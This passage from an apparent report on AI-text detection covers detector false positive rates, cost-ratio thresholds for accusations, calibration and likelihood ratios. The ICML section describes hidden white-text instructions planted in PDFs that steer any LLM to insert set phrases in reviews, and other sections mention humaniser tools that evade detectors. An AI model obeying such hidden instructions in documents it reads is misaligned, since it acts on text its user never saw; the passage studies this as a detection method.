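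Short texts are harder for detectors to judge. The Amazon reviews in Jabarian and Imas's study average 80 words, and GPTZero flagged 2.4% of them, Originality.ai 1.7% and Pangram 0.5%. These figures favour the detectors, because the researchers chose each detector's threshold for each genre using the same texts.

One brand of detector can have very different false positive rates within a single genre. Originality.ai flagged 0.25% of Jabarian and Imas's extracts from novels published before 2000, and 9.7% of Epoch AI's fiction by contemporary authors. The two tests used different versions, thresholds and prose. A creative writing teacher who relied on the result for the novels would have expected one false flag in 400 human-written stories, but might have got about one in ten.

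The admissions essays are the most relevant recent test for non-native writers. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero made more errors on international applicants, or on people who had taken the TOEFL or a similar test. This contradicts the 2023 pattern, at least for one current product, but applicants to a competitive American master's programme probably write better English than many first-year students. None of the evaluations in the table gives a separate rate for students with disabilities, and none tested Turnitin, whose detector highlighted the paramedic student's essay at ACU. Turnitin claims a false positive rate below 4% for single sentences, according to Pudasaini and colleagues.

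Differences between disciplines are harder to interpret. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology, while GPTZero flagged 1.1% and 15.2%. Theologians may use AI more than chemists, or the detectors may be more likely to flag theology written without AI. Neither product flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which favours the first explanation, but by the rule of three the false positive rate for that group could still be as high as about 4%.

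### The cost of counting "mixed" labels

Whether a detector's error rate is low depends on which labels trigger action, because Pangram and GPTZero can each label a text "mixed" instead of "AI". Among the admissions essays from before ChatGPT, Pangram labeled at most 0.1% "AI" in any year. Counting "mixed" labels too raised the figure to between 1.4% and 2.8%.

The gap between the error rate for "AI" labels alone and the rate for "AI" or "mixed" labels widens when a person submits several texts. In 2022, Pangram labelled at least one essay as AI for 0.5% of applicants, and at least one as AI or mixed for 11.9%. If an admissions office quoted the 0.5% rate but questioned everyone with an essay labelled AI or mixed, the quoted rate would be about 24 times too low. The gap was smaller for GPTZero's high-confidence labels that year, with 1.4% of applicants having at least one essay labelled AI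 and 4.3% having at least one labelled AI or mixed.

An office that forbids all use of AI has a reason to count "mixed" labels as positives, since a partly AI-written essay breaks its rules. It then needs the false positive rate for the "AI" and "mixed" labels combined, which is likely to be at least several times higher than the rate for "AI" alone.

### Edited, translated and polished writing

Most evaluations so far use prose that is wholly human-written or wholly AI-written. But students also send drafts to tutors, translate their own work or ask a chatbot to fix their grammar, and the rules often allow at least some of this.

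Park and colleagues isolated the effect of human editing by comparing each manuscript before and after a professional editor revised it, with the author and content unchanged. The editing company allows its editors to use AI only to check grammar. After editing, Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while that of MAGE, a classifier trained on examples, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. Help from a tutor could therefore raise or lower a student's risk of being falsely flagged, depending on which detector the university uses, though for six of the 13 detectors the change in score was too small to matter in practice.

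Some scientific conferences let referees polish their reports with AI but forbid them to have an AI write the reports. To test detectors on polished reports, Saha and colleagues asked five language models to improve the grammar, flow and clarity of human-written reports without changing their meaning or technical content. They discarded any result more than 1.25 times as long as the original. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reports as AI, and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. The researchers checked these cases by hand and found no new technical content that could explain the flags.

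The detectors' error rates depended on which chatbot had polished the text. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reports polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen-3-30B, while GPTZero flagged 1.3% and 9.2%. Translation by a language model produced error rates similar to those for polishing, but Grammarly-style corrections did not. The evidence on translated work is still limited because it comes from only one experiment.

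When the researchers attached the scientific paper, left out the instruction to preserve content or allowed a generous word limit, the models tended to add material, and Pangram then labelled about 20% of the reports as AI. Honest referees fared worse if they used a humaniser, which is software that rewrites text to evade detectors. GPTZero labelled 3.0% of one set of polished reports as AI, and 65.6% after a humaniser had rewritten them.

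Karr and colleagues report much higher flag rates for AI-reworded abstracts, 64% for Pangram and 38% for GPTZero. Their prompt asked for better prose that sounded more human and did not limit the model to fixing grammar, so the model probably changed more. They also counted any score of 0.5 or more as a flag, whereas Saha and colleagues counted only the "AI" label. Counting "mixed" as well would have raised Saha and colleagues' flag rates for polished reports to about 25% for Pangram and about 90% for GPTZero. The two products evidently use very different thresholds to separate "human" from "mixed".

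Permitted polishing could account for nearly all of a university's false accusations. Suppose half of its honest students polish their essays within the rules, and the detector flags 3.1% of polished essays and 0.1% of untouched ones. The detector then falsely flags 1.6% of honest students, and 97% of those students polished their essays. The university would discover this only if its test of the detector included polished essays. Saha and colleagues used reports of about 350 words and caution against applying their rate to full-length papers, which Pangram scores in many separate pieces.

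### Garland's lower limits on false flags

Better engineering could not lower the false positive rate below Garland's minimum, which would apply even if AI models stopped improving.

That minimum depends on the total variation distance between the student's writing and the AI's. For any collection of texts, there may be a gap between the probability that a student's essay falls in that collection and the probability that an AI's essay does. The total variation distance is the largest such gap across all collections. It is 0 if the two write identically and 1 if they never produce the same text, so the 95% overlap in Garland's example is a distance of 0.05.

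A detector divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it does not, so the flagged texts are one such collection. A student's chance of a flag on an honest essay can therefore fall below the detector's recall by no more than the distance, which gives the minimum of 75% in Garland's example. Even if the detector never errs on anyone else, the students close to AI output set a minimum for the average:

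average false positive rate ≥ share of students close to AI × (recall − distance)

Garland derives two more limits from the same inequality. First, if a university promises every student a false positive rate of at most 1%, and the student whose writing is closest to AI output is at a distance of 0.05, the detector's recall cannot exceed 6%. Any higher recall would push that student's rate above 1%. A vendor's claimed rate of 1% is an average, and no vendor can extend it to every individual without knowing how the most AI-like student writes. Second, the average false positive rate for a group, such as second-language writers, is at least the recall minus the distance between the group's pooled writing and AI output.

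The mathematics is correct, and the dispute is about the inputs, which nobody has measured. Garland chose the example's values, 10% of students and a distance of 0.05, to match the high error rates in earlier studies. Garland also argues that a share between 5% and 20% is plausible, because international students make up a fifth to a third of enrolments at diverse universities and because Liang and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 61.3%. That rate is weak evidence that these students' writing is close to an AI's, since a poor detector can also flag writing that is nothing like an AI's.

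A good detector, on the other hand, can show that they are far apart. Rearranging the inequality gives:

distance ≥ recall − false positive rate

Pangram flagged all 297 of Epoch AI's plainly prompted passages and none of the 495 human ones. Even with cautious upper limits of 3% for false positives and 1% for missed AI text, the distance between the human authors' pooled writing and the AI's is at least 0.96. When the AI imitated scientific authors, Pangram flagged 74 of 99 passages and none of the 165 human ones, which supports a lower bound of only about 0.75. Garland treats AI output as a single fixed source, but the distance depends on what the user asks the model to do.

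The pooled distance does not rule out a few people whose writing is close to AI output. If one writer in 100 were like this, a sample of 99 authors would include none of them 37% of the time. The 0.4% limit from the admissions essays comes from far more people, but at a university of 20,000 students, the detector could still flag most of the honest essays written by as many as 80 of them.

### When the average rate does not apply to the accused

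For most students, a flag for wholly AI-written text from one of the better products is now strong evidence. With a false positive rate of 0.3% and recall of 99%, a flag multiplies the odds that AI wrote the essay by 330. If AI wrote 10% of the essays, a flagged essay has about a 97% chance of being AI-written.

That calculation assumes the accused is a typical student. Suppose the detector also flags two of ten essays that this student wrote before ChatGPT or under supervision. The student's own false positive rate is then probably nearer 20% than 0.3%, although ten essays are too few to estimate it precisely. At 20%, the new flag multiplies the odds by only about five, and the probability falls to about 36%.

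Earlier essays can also count against the accused. If a student's writing were as close to AI output as Garland supposes, the detector would flag at least three quarters of the student's honest essays. The chance that it would flag none of three earlier essays of the same kind is below 2%. So if it flags none of them, the student is unlikely to be one of the rare people who naturally write like an AI model, and the flag on the new essay keeps most of its strength as evidence.

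Comparing a detector's results on a student's old and new essays is fair only if the student wrote both in the same way. A student who now polishes drafts with a permitted chatbot, but did not in 2021, has a higher risk of a false flag today than the earlier essays suggest. In that case, a better test is to polish one of the old essays with the same chatbot and the same prompt, then run the detector on the result.

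## Setting the threshold from the cost of each mistake

A university that puts the chance of cheating at 97%, or at 36%, still has to decide whether that is enough to act on. The answer depends on how much harm it would do to accuse an innocent student and how much it would do to let a guilty one go, which is a miss. In the late 1960s the legal scholars Kaplan and Cullison independently worked out how to weigh these two mistakes in criminal trials, and their method fits any accusation.

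### The cost-ratio rule

Let p be the probability of guilt given all the evidence, C_false the cost of a false accusation and C_miss the cost of a miss. Accusing someone is a mistake only if the person is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the person is guilty, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Accusing is the better choice when its expected cost is lower:

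(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

Rearranging this gives the cost-ratio rule:

act only if p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad a false accusation is relative to a miss, so nobody has to put a number on the harm of a lost degree. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false accusation is 10 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, and if it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 99%.

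People have long disagreed about the ratio. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Voltaire's figure was two and Benjamin Franklin's was a hundred (Jellema 2025, *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*). Under the rule, the threshold would be 91% for Blackstone's ratio, 67% for Voltaire's and 99% for Franklin's.

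The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the same rule and warns that a ratio of ten to one doesn't mean ten guilty people will escape for every innocent person punished. The number of mistakes of each kind depends on how strong the evidence is across all the cases. If it is nearly conclusive in every case, there will be few of either.

Critics object that the rule counts only mistakes and gives no value to correct decisions. Jellema takes an example from the legal scholar Lillquist, who gives a correct conviction a value of +1, a false acquittal −1, a correct acquittal 0 and a false conviction −10. A false conviction is still ten times as bad as a false acquittal, but the threshold falls to 83%. Acquitting a guilty person instead of convicting them now loses two units, from +1 to −1, so the effective ratio is 10 to 2. Published proposals that all start from ten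 to one put the threshold between 55% and 95%, depending on how they value correct outcomes. The rule still works if each cost is the difference between deciding wrongly and deciding correctly about the same person, but an institution then has to state what it gains by catching someone as well as what it loses by missing them.

### From a probability to a maximum false positive rate

Bayes' rule converts the required probability into a limit on the detector's errors. Solving the earlier formula for the false positive rate gives:

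maximum false positive rate = recall × base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision

If 10% of essays are AI-written and a detector catches 80% of them, it correctly flags about 8.9 essays for every 100 honest students. A precision of 91% allows about one false flag for every ten correct ones, so the detector may flag at most 0.89% of honest students. A precision of 99% allows about one for every hundred, which lowers the limit to 0.089%. If only 1% of essays are AI-written, the limits fall to 0.081% and 0.0081%.

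The university can then choose a cut-off score that only this share of known human texts reaches. For example, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) set a false positive rate of 1% by placing its threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of 5,000 abstracts, so about 50 scored above it. For a rate of 0.089%, only four or five of the 5,000 could score above the threshold, so its position would depend on a few unusual texts.

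The same cut-off score can give very different error rates in different detectors, so a cut-off of 0.95 does not mean 5% errors. *Who Writes What* (2025) cites results from the RAID benchmark for eight open detectors. At a cut-off of 0.95, LLMDet flagged 75.3% of human texts and Binoculars flagged none. At 0.5, the rates ranged from zero for Binoculars to 99.3% for GLTR.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions first choose the highest false positive rate they will accept, which they call a policy cap, and then set the cut-off to meet it. Pangram was the only detector they tested that met a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy. A cap is useful, but it ignores the base rate. If a detector has 80% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate, 95% of the essays it flags are AI-written when AI wrote a tenth of all the essays, but only 62% are when AI wrote a hundredth. An institution that uses the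 same cap in a course where cheating is rarer may therefore make a larger share of false accusations than it meant to accept.

Jabarian and Imas also tested each detector at the threshold that maximises recall minus the false positive rate. If a tenth of 10,000 essays are AI-written, each extra percentage point of recall catches 10 more guilty students, while each extra percentage point of false positives accuses 90 more innocent ones. This threshold gives the two points equal weight, so it treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false accusation. A university that accepts a vendor's "optimal" threshold may therefore have unknowingly adopted the opposite of Blackstone's principle.

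### Cases just above the threshold

A detector whose false positive rate is right at the maximum gives the university no net benefit. At that rate, 0.89%, the detector in the example correctly flags 800 of 10,000 essays and wrongly flags 80. If each false accusation does ten times as much harm as a miss, the harm from the 80 false accusations cancels the benefit of catching 800 cheats. A useful detector needs a false positive rate well below the maximum.

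Precision is also an average over everyone flagged, and some flags are much weaker than others. Suppose that 100,000 students each submit an essay, AI wrote 10,000 of the essays, and the detector correctly flags 8,000 and wrongly flags 80, so 99% of its flags are right. Suppose also that the 90 flagged essays with the lowest scores are 45 written by AI and 45 written by students. If the university punished a student from that group, it would have a 50% chance of punishing an innocent person, even though it could truthfully say at the hearing that 99% of the detector's flags are right.

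If the university raised the threshold just enough to stop flagging those 90 essays, it would lose fewer than 1% of its correct flags and more than half of its false ones. If a false accusation does 10 times as much harm as a missed case, the change avoids 450 units of harm and adds 45.

Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, analyse the same problem for researchers who test many hypotheses. They apply the cost-ratio rule to each result, accepting it only if its own probability of being right is high enough. In some of their simulations, the weakest result accepted by a standard method, which keeps the average share of false results at 5%, was false more than 30% of the time. Their advice applies directly to detectors, where the question is what share of the flagged cases that a slightly higher threshold would remove are wrong.

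A university can estimate precision near its threshold by counting how many known human and known AI texts score in a narrow band just above it. With a strict threshold, very few human texts will land there, so the estimate will be rough. It is safer to treat scores just above the threshold as no finding. An accused student whose score is near the threshold should ask for the precision at that score, because the overall precision is a poor guide to their case.

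### Higher thresholds for more serious actions

The harm from a false accusation depends on what the institution does with it, so one detector can need several thresholds. The ratios in this table are illustrations, and the last column assumes 80% recall and a 10% base rate.

| Action | Cost of acting wrongly, if a miss costs 1 | Probability of guilt needed | Maximum false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
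| Private conversation | 1 | 50% | 8.9% |
| Failing mark | 10 | 91% | 0.89% |
| Arrest | 20 | 95% | 0.44% |
| Public naming | 100 | 99% | 0.089% |

Public naming comes last because a later correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the accusation. The real limits for arrests and public naming will usually be much lower than the table shows, because those accusations often follow a search through many people and have a far lower base rate.

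Law has a similar scale. Some legal theorists read "balance of probabilities", the usual civil standard, as a probability above 50%. They put "clear and convincing evidence", which some courts require before committing a person to hospital, at about 75% to 80%, and proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 95%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reading is contested and that some judges refuse to define reasonable doubt. The scale is still a useful check on a threshold. A university that expels students on the balance of probabilities is in effect deciding that expelling an honest student is no worse than letting a cheating student graduate. That standard seems defensible for requiring a student to resubmit an essay, but very hard to defend for expulsion.

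*Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) ties the threshold to the severity of the punishment an innocent person would suffer. If three years in prison count as one unit, a 30-year sentence for murder under Dutch law gives a cost ratio of 10 and a threshold of 91%. Shoplifting, with a maximum of four years and a fine of €27,500, gives a ratio of about 1.35 and a threshold of 57%. Few people would accept a four-year sentence with a 43% chance that the prisoner is innocent. Günther offers the numbers only as a proof of concept and admits that severity is hard to measure. Letting the threshold rise with the punishment still makes sense, but the resulting thresholds depend heavily on the choice of unit.

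A low threshold for a conversation also makes sense only if the conversation is a small burden on the student. An instructor who asks how a student reached an argument takes up ten minutes of the student's time and may learn something that settles the matter. A months-long inquiry like ACU's should have the same threshold as a penalty, whatever the institution calls it.

### The case for weighting misses more heavily

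Not everyone accepts that false accusations are the worse mistake. A student who cheats successfully may take a prize or a place from an honest one, and others who see it work may cheat too. The argument is stronger in security, since a missed attacker can harm many people. Jellema cites a 1977 argument by Monahan that for preventive sanctions, such as detaining someone thought dangerous, a miss can be worse than detaining a harmless person. Under some assumptions about how bad each mistake is, the formula then puts the threshold below 50%, which implies that the authorities should act against some people who are probably innocent.

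Günther rejects any threshold below one half, arguing that a false conviction is always worse than a false acquittal. Both fail to do justice, but only a false conviction also punishes someone who does not deserve it. The argument depends on leaving out the benefits of deterring or locking up dangerous people, which Günther does explicitly. People who accept a lower threshold want to count those benefits, so this is a good argument about punishment but a weaker one about prevention.

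If police charge the wrong person with a robbery, the robber also goes free. A false accusation in an identification case therefore does all the harm of a miss and also harms an innocent person, which always puts the threshold for accusing someone above 50%.

British police have already had to make this choice with facial recognition, which they use to search about 19 million custody photographs for faces that match a suspect's image. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that a government-commissioned review found the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Police chiefs raised the match threshold in 2024, which greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. They reversed the change a month later, after forces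 complained about losing leads.

Those figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct, so it is unclear how many real suspects the higher threshold would have missed. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a later test treats the results as intelligence rather than evidence, and requires officers to review each match by eye and look for corroboration before acting. If officers do that every time, a low threshold may be reasonable, because a match leads only to a check. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but it is not known how many people they had questioned after a wrong match. At some settings the system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women, so an estimate of the average harm would not show which groups are harmed most.

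Misses matter less when people offend repeatedly. If a detector catches only 30% of AI-written essays, a student who submits ten has a 97% chance of being flagged at least once, provided the detector's misses are independent. A student who runs every essay through the same evasion software may never be flagged, but a slightly lower threshold might not catch that student either. If misses are a concern, more supervised work or quick checks on more people are usually better than accusations based on weaker evidence.

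### ICML 2026: near-certainty at the price of many misses

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) built a detection method that shows how much an institution can reduce false accusations if it accepts missing some cases. Many of the researchers who review papers submitted to the conference now use large language models (LLMs), and the organisers had to decide how much LLM use to allow.

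*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025), written by the conference's chairs, set out two policies for reviewers. Policy A banned LLMs, and Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their text. Small surveys, with 150 and 74 respondents, had found reviewers split, with about 40% strongly preferring a ban and 30% strongly preferring permission. Reviewers stated their preferences, and the organisers did not assign Policy A to anyone who strongly preferred B. Policy A removed an ambiguity that undermines most AI detection, where even a correct finding of LLM use may describe something the rules allowed. Its reviewers had agreed not to use LLMs, and ICML's *LLM Policy* made an exception only for inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers.

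Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. For each paper, the organisers pick a phrase at random from a long list. They then hide an instruction in the PDF, for example in white text on a white page, for any LLM to include that phrase in its review. Reviewers who give the file to a chatbot and paste in the answer will often submit the phrase, while those who read the paper normally never see the instruction and would use the phrase only by chance.

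The chance of a false match doesn't depend on how the reviewer writes. One version of the method picks the first five words of the review from 1,200 combinations, so someone who starts every review with the same stock opening still has at most a 1 in 1,200 chance of matching the one chosen for a given paper. A style-based detector would tend to flag that person every time, which is the clustering of errors that Garland warns about. The organisers also know the false positive rate from the size of their list, so they don't need thousands of old reviews to measure it.

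At a large conference, even a false positive rate of 0.01% would mean about eight wrong flags in 80,000 honest reviews. Rao and colleagues therefore limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole collection. The organisers choose a phrase for each paper from a list of W phrases. If phrases from the list appear N times in all the human-written reviews, the chance that any of them matches the phrase chosen for its paper is at most N/W. In 10,022 reviews from 2021, made-up citations from a list of 109,989 appeared about 320 times by coincidence, so the chance of even one false flag was at most about 0.3%. If that is still too high, the method discards the most common phrases, or the reviews with the most matches, before checking which phrase the organisers chose.

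They tested the method on those reviews and another 28,028 from 2024, none of which came from a paper with a hidden instruction. To each set they added 100 LLM-written reviews carrying the hidden phrase. With the family-wise limit in place, the method flagged none of the real reviews. It caught between 92% and all of the added ones with the made-up citation, but far fewer with shorter lists of phrases.

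ICML drew two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues put the family-wise error rate for Policy A reviews at 0.0001, or a one in 10,000 chance of even one wrong flag. A person also checked every flag, in case the reviewer had only noticed the hidden instruction and mentioned it.

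The method flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. ICML requires each submission to nominate one of its authors as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing for that reason. The organisers rejected the 497 papers tied to those 398 people without further review. They removed 51 reviewers from the pool because the method had flagged more than half of their reviews.

A false accusation here would have been very harmful, because the reviewer and their co-authors would have lost their paper, and ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to keep violators' names and pass them to other conferences and journals that ask. If a false accusation were 100 times as bad as a miss, recall were 80% and 1% of reviewers had broken the rule, the maximum acceptable false positive rate would be 0.0081%. Showing that an ordinary detector met that limit would take about 37,000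 human-written reviews with no flags. ICML's false positive rate was far below the limit because it chose phrases at random.

In exchange, the method missed an unknown and probably large number of violations. It works only if the reviewer gives the LLM the PDF, the LLM follows the instruction and the reviewer leaves the phrases in. Most leading models complied more than 80% of the time in the organisers' tests, but anyone who knew about the trick could avoid it, and it was public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it may catch only some of the most careless cases. The 1% is therefore a minimum for violations, and the absence of a flag is almost no evidence that a reviewer kept the agreement.

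The 0.0001 covers only coincidence, not the possibility that, for example, a colleague drafted the review with a chatbot, although the reviewer would still have submitted it. In Schnell's chain of claims, the hidden phrases support the step from "a machine produced this text" to "this person used AI", which a style-based detector cannot do, and the ban the reviewer had agreed to is the rule they broke. Agarwal and colleagues say they are not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A flagged reviewer may have read the paper closely and formed a sound opinion, so the evidence would not support a charge of laziness or dishonest assessment.

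### ICLR 2026: detector scores as a reason to look

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) faced the same problem with weaker evidence and a more permissive rule, which allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it. In late 2025 Pangram scanned the conference's 75,800 reviews and labelled 21% as fully AI-generated. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* reports that Pangram labelled none of more than 10,000 reviews from 2022 that way.

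By the rule of three, that puts the false positive rate on untouched human reviews below about 0.03%, so at most about one in 700 of the 2026 labels could be an error of that kind. Saha and colleagues object that the 21% may include reviews that people wrote and an AI then reworked. The 3.1% rate they found for careful polishing could explain only a small part of the 21%. The rate of about 20% they found when the chatbot had more freedom could explain nearly all of it, but only if almost every reviewer had worked that way. Most of the labels were probably right that an AI had supplied much of the text, but they couldn't show whether the reviewer had formed the judgement in it, which was what ICLR cared about.

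ICLR announced in November 2025 that, because of the risk of false positives, it would use detectors only to decide which papers and reviews to examine. It said it would act against a paper only if an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees reviewing, found concrete evidence such as invented references. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) describes running two detectors on every review and telling area chairs which reviews both detectors had labelled as entirely LLM-generated. The chairs could then count the label as one sign of a poor review, as they would if a review were very short. ICLR removes reviewers from its pool if chairs repeatedly flag them for low quality.

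The conference rejected papers outright for citing references that did not exist, which anyone can check. The detection software had a high false positive rate. For instance, it flagged real papers whose foreign titles an author had translated into English. An area chair checked each flag, and the programme chairs checked it again. At least three people looked at every affected paper, and authors could appeal. The software's errors did little harm because a wrong flag took up only a few minutes of a chair's time.

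One weakness of ICLR's approach is that an area chair who learns by email that two detectors have flagged a review may read it less generously, so the chair's judgement of its quality is no longer independent of the detectors' scores. To get better evidence, the conference's newer *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses an LLM to write or edit a review to also submit the assessment they wrote without it and what they typed into the LLM. A large mismatch between that assessment and the final review counts as misrepresentation. Organisers can then compare what the two documents say about the paper, although a reviewer who has an LLM write both may still escape detection.

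## Reporting confidence so that others can check it

The cost-ratio rule requires a probability of guilt. Many attribution tools seem to supply one, such as a detector's "98%" or a chatbot's "90% sure", but an institution can use such a number in the rule only if somebody has checked it against cases with known answers. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that claims made with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten.

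### Comparing stated confidence with results

To check calibration, an evaluator collects claims with known answers, groups them by stated confidence and counts how many in each group were right. The table shows invented results for 1,000 claims that a particular person wrote a particular text, with 100 claims in each group.

| Stated confidence | Claims that were right | Gap in percentage points |
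|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 of 100 | 1 |
| 15% | 12 of 100 | 3 |
| 25% | 20 of 100 | 5 |
| 35% | 30 of 100 | 5 |
| 45% | 36 of 100 | 9 |
| 55% | 45 of 100 | 10 |
| 65% | 52 of 100 | 13 |
| 75% | 60 of 100 | 15 |
| 85% | 68 of 100 | 17 |
| 95% | 78 of 100 | 17 |

This system is overconfident at every level. An institution that uses Blackstone's ratio, with its threshold of 91%, would act only on the last group. It would expect to make five false accusations but would make 22.

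The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap across groups, weighted by the number of claims in each. The ten groups here are the same size, so the ECE is the sum of the gaps, 95 points, divided by ten, or 9.5 points. That average understates the gap at the threshold, which is 17 points. The threshold gap is uncertain because that group has only 100 claims, so the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 69% to 85%.

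A system can have a low ECE and still be no help in telling right claims from wrong ones. In the table, 405 of the 1,000 claims were right, so a system that gave every claim a confidence of 40.5% would have an ECE of zero.

The Brier score measures both things at once. For each claim, the evaluator subtracts the outcome (1 if the claim was right, 0 if it was wrong) from the stated probability and squares the result. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A right claim made at 95% scores 0.0025 and a wrong one scores 0.9025, so the last group averages (78 × 0.0025 + 22 × 0.9025) / 100, or about 0.20. The average over all ten groups is 0.199, compared with 0.241 for the system that always answers 40.5%.

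If the developers relabelled each group with its actual success rate, the ECE would fall to zero but the Brier score would fall only to 0.187. Relabelling would make the stated confidence match the success rate, but the system would be no better at separating right claims from wrong ones.

### Why a new base rate breaks calibration

Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which AI wrote half the essays, like the mix that Baidya and colleagues used for training. A score of 98% then means the odds that AI wrote the essay are 49 to 1. The odds before the test were even, so the score multiplied them by 49. In a course where AI wrote 10% of the essays, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same score raises them to 49 to 9, a probability of 84%. Where AI wrote 1% of the essays, the probability is 33%, although the software still displays 98%.

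A university can correct the score if the vendor states the mix of texts behind it:

correct odds = stated odds × (odds from the new base rate / odds from the old one)

The correction assumes that human and AI essays in the course resemble those in the vendor's test. If the students write differently, the factor of 49 is wrong too, and the university has to recalibrate the scores on its own texts. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, found a similar problem when language models extracted the names of hacking groups and software vulnerabilities from security reports. Confidence cut-offs set on one collection of reports did not work on a newer one.

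### Likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists report a likelihood ratio, which leaves out the base rate, and the court or employer combines it with the other evidence. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) describes this approach, which is well established for DNA but fairly new for text. Analysts often give the ratio's base-10 logarithm, so a value of 4 means that the evidence is 10,000 times more probable if the suspect wrote the text than if somebody else did.

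Suppose someone leaks a company memo to a newspaper with an anonymous note, and the company suspects one employee. An analyst compares the note with the employee's past emails and gets a similarity score, then runs the same comparison on pairs of texts whose authors are known. Among pairs with the same author, 30% score in the same narrow band as the note and emails, compared with 0.3% of pairs with different authors. The likelihood ratio is 30 / 0.3, or 100.

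What that implies depends on who else could have written the note:

| Possible authors, equally likely beforehand | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99% |
| 50 | 2% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The analyst should report that the similarity is 100 times more probable if the employee wrote the note than if another member of staff did. Reporting a 99% probability that the employee wrote it would assume that there were only two suspects, and it is the company's job to establish how many there were.

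Methods that compute the ratio directly need checking too. LambdaG, the method from *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), replaces content words with their parts of speech, so that "the dog slept under the table" becomes "the N V under the N". It then estimates how probable each word or marker is under a model of the suspect's grammar and under models of other people's, and adds up the logarithms of the ratios. Barlow and colleagues show that its raw scores are far too large, with many between 50 and 100 and one above 3,000. They suggest that the method treats every repetition of a habit as new evidence.

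Analysts usually rescale the scores with a statistical model fitted to pairs of texts with known authors. Barlow and colleagues tried a shortcut that needs no such pairs. They multiplied the score by the share of words that occur only once in the disputed text, which lowers the score more for repetitive texts. Across 15 collections of texts, the shortcut beat the usual method in about 45% of tests.

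They judged both by the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which penalises ratios that support the wrong conclusion. The penalty for a ratio of 100 is 0.014 if one person wrote both texts and 6.7 if different people did. The cost averages these penalties over both kinds of pair, so a method that always reports a ratio of 1 has a cost of 1. LambdaG's raw scores had a cost above 1 on every collection, so taking them at face value was worse than having no evidence. The cost has two parts, and rescaling can remove the part due to poor calibration but not the part due to poor discrimination.

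### Objections to likelihood ratios

The ratio depends on whom the analyst counts as "somebody else". If colleagues share a house style, 3% of pairs of emails by different colleagues might reach the same band, and the ratio would fall from 100 to 10. Barlow and colleagues add that the result also depends on how the analyst pairs texts by different authors, and that there is little evidence about which way is best. For something like a threatening letter, suitable comparison texts may not exist. Opposing experts can therefore reach different ratios from the same documents. That is a good reason to publish the comparison data with the ratio, but not to abandon the ratio, because analysts would still make the same choices without showing them.

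Imitation is a harder problem. When Jamie Starbuck impersonated his wife, Debbie, in writing, he copied her fondness for semicolons but used more of them than she did. LambdaG would have counted each one as evidence that she was the writer. The ratio compares the suspect with an ordinary other writer, so it doesn't account for someone deliberately copying the suspect.

Language models make it easier to copy someone's writing style. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote Reddit comments in the style of particular accounts, given only the username and the forum. The researchers then asked the same model who had written them. For 74 of the 166 accounts that it said it knew and could recognise from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the account's owner.

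There is also no agreed threshold for an acceptable log-likelihood-ratio cost. Many readers have trouble combining a likelihood ratio with a prior, and the students Thompson and Schumann tested mostly underestimated the probability of guilt. Analysts can help by printing a table, like the one for the leaked memo, that shows the result for several priors without choosing one.

### "Very likely" and "high confidence"

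Some institutions report confidence in words. Sherman Kent pointed out in 1964, in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, that the most important passages in intelligence reports contain far more estimates than facts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has since fixed what some of the words mean. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, sets this scale:

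| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

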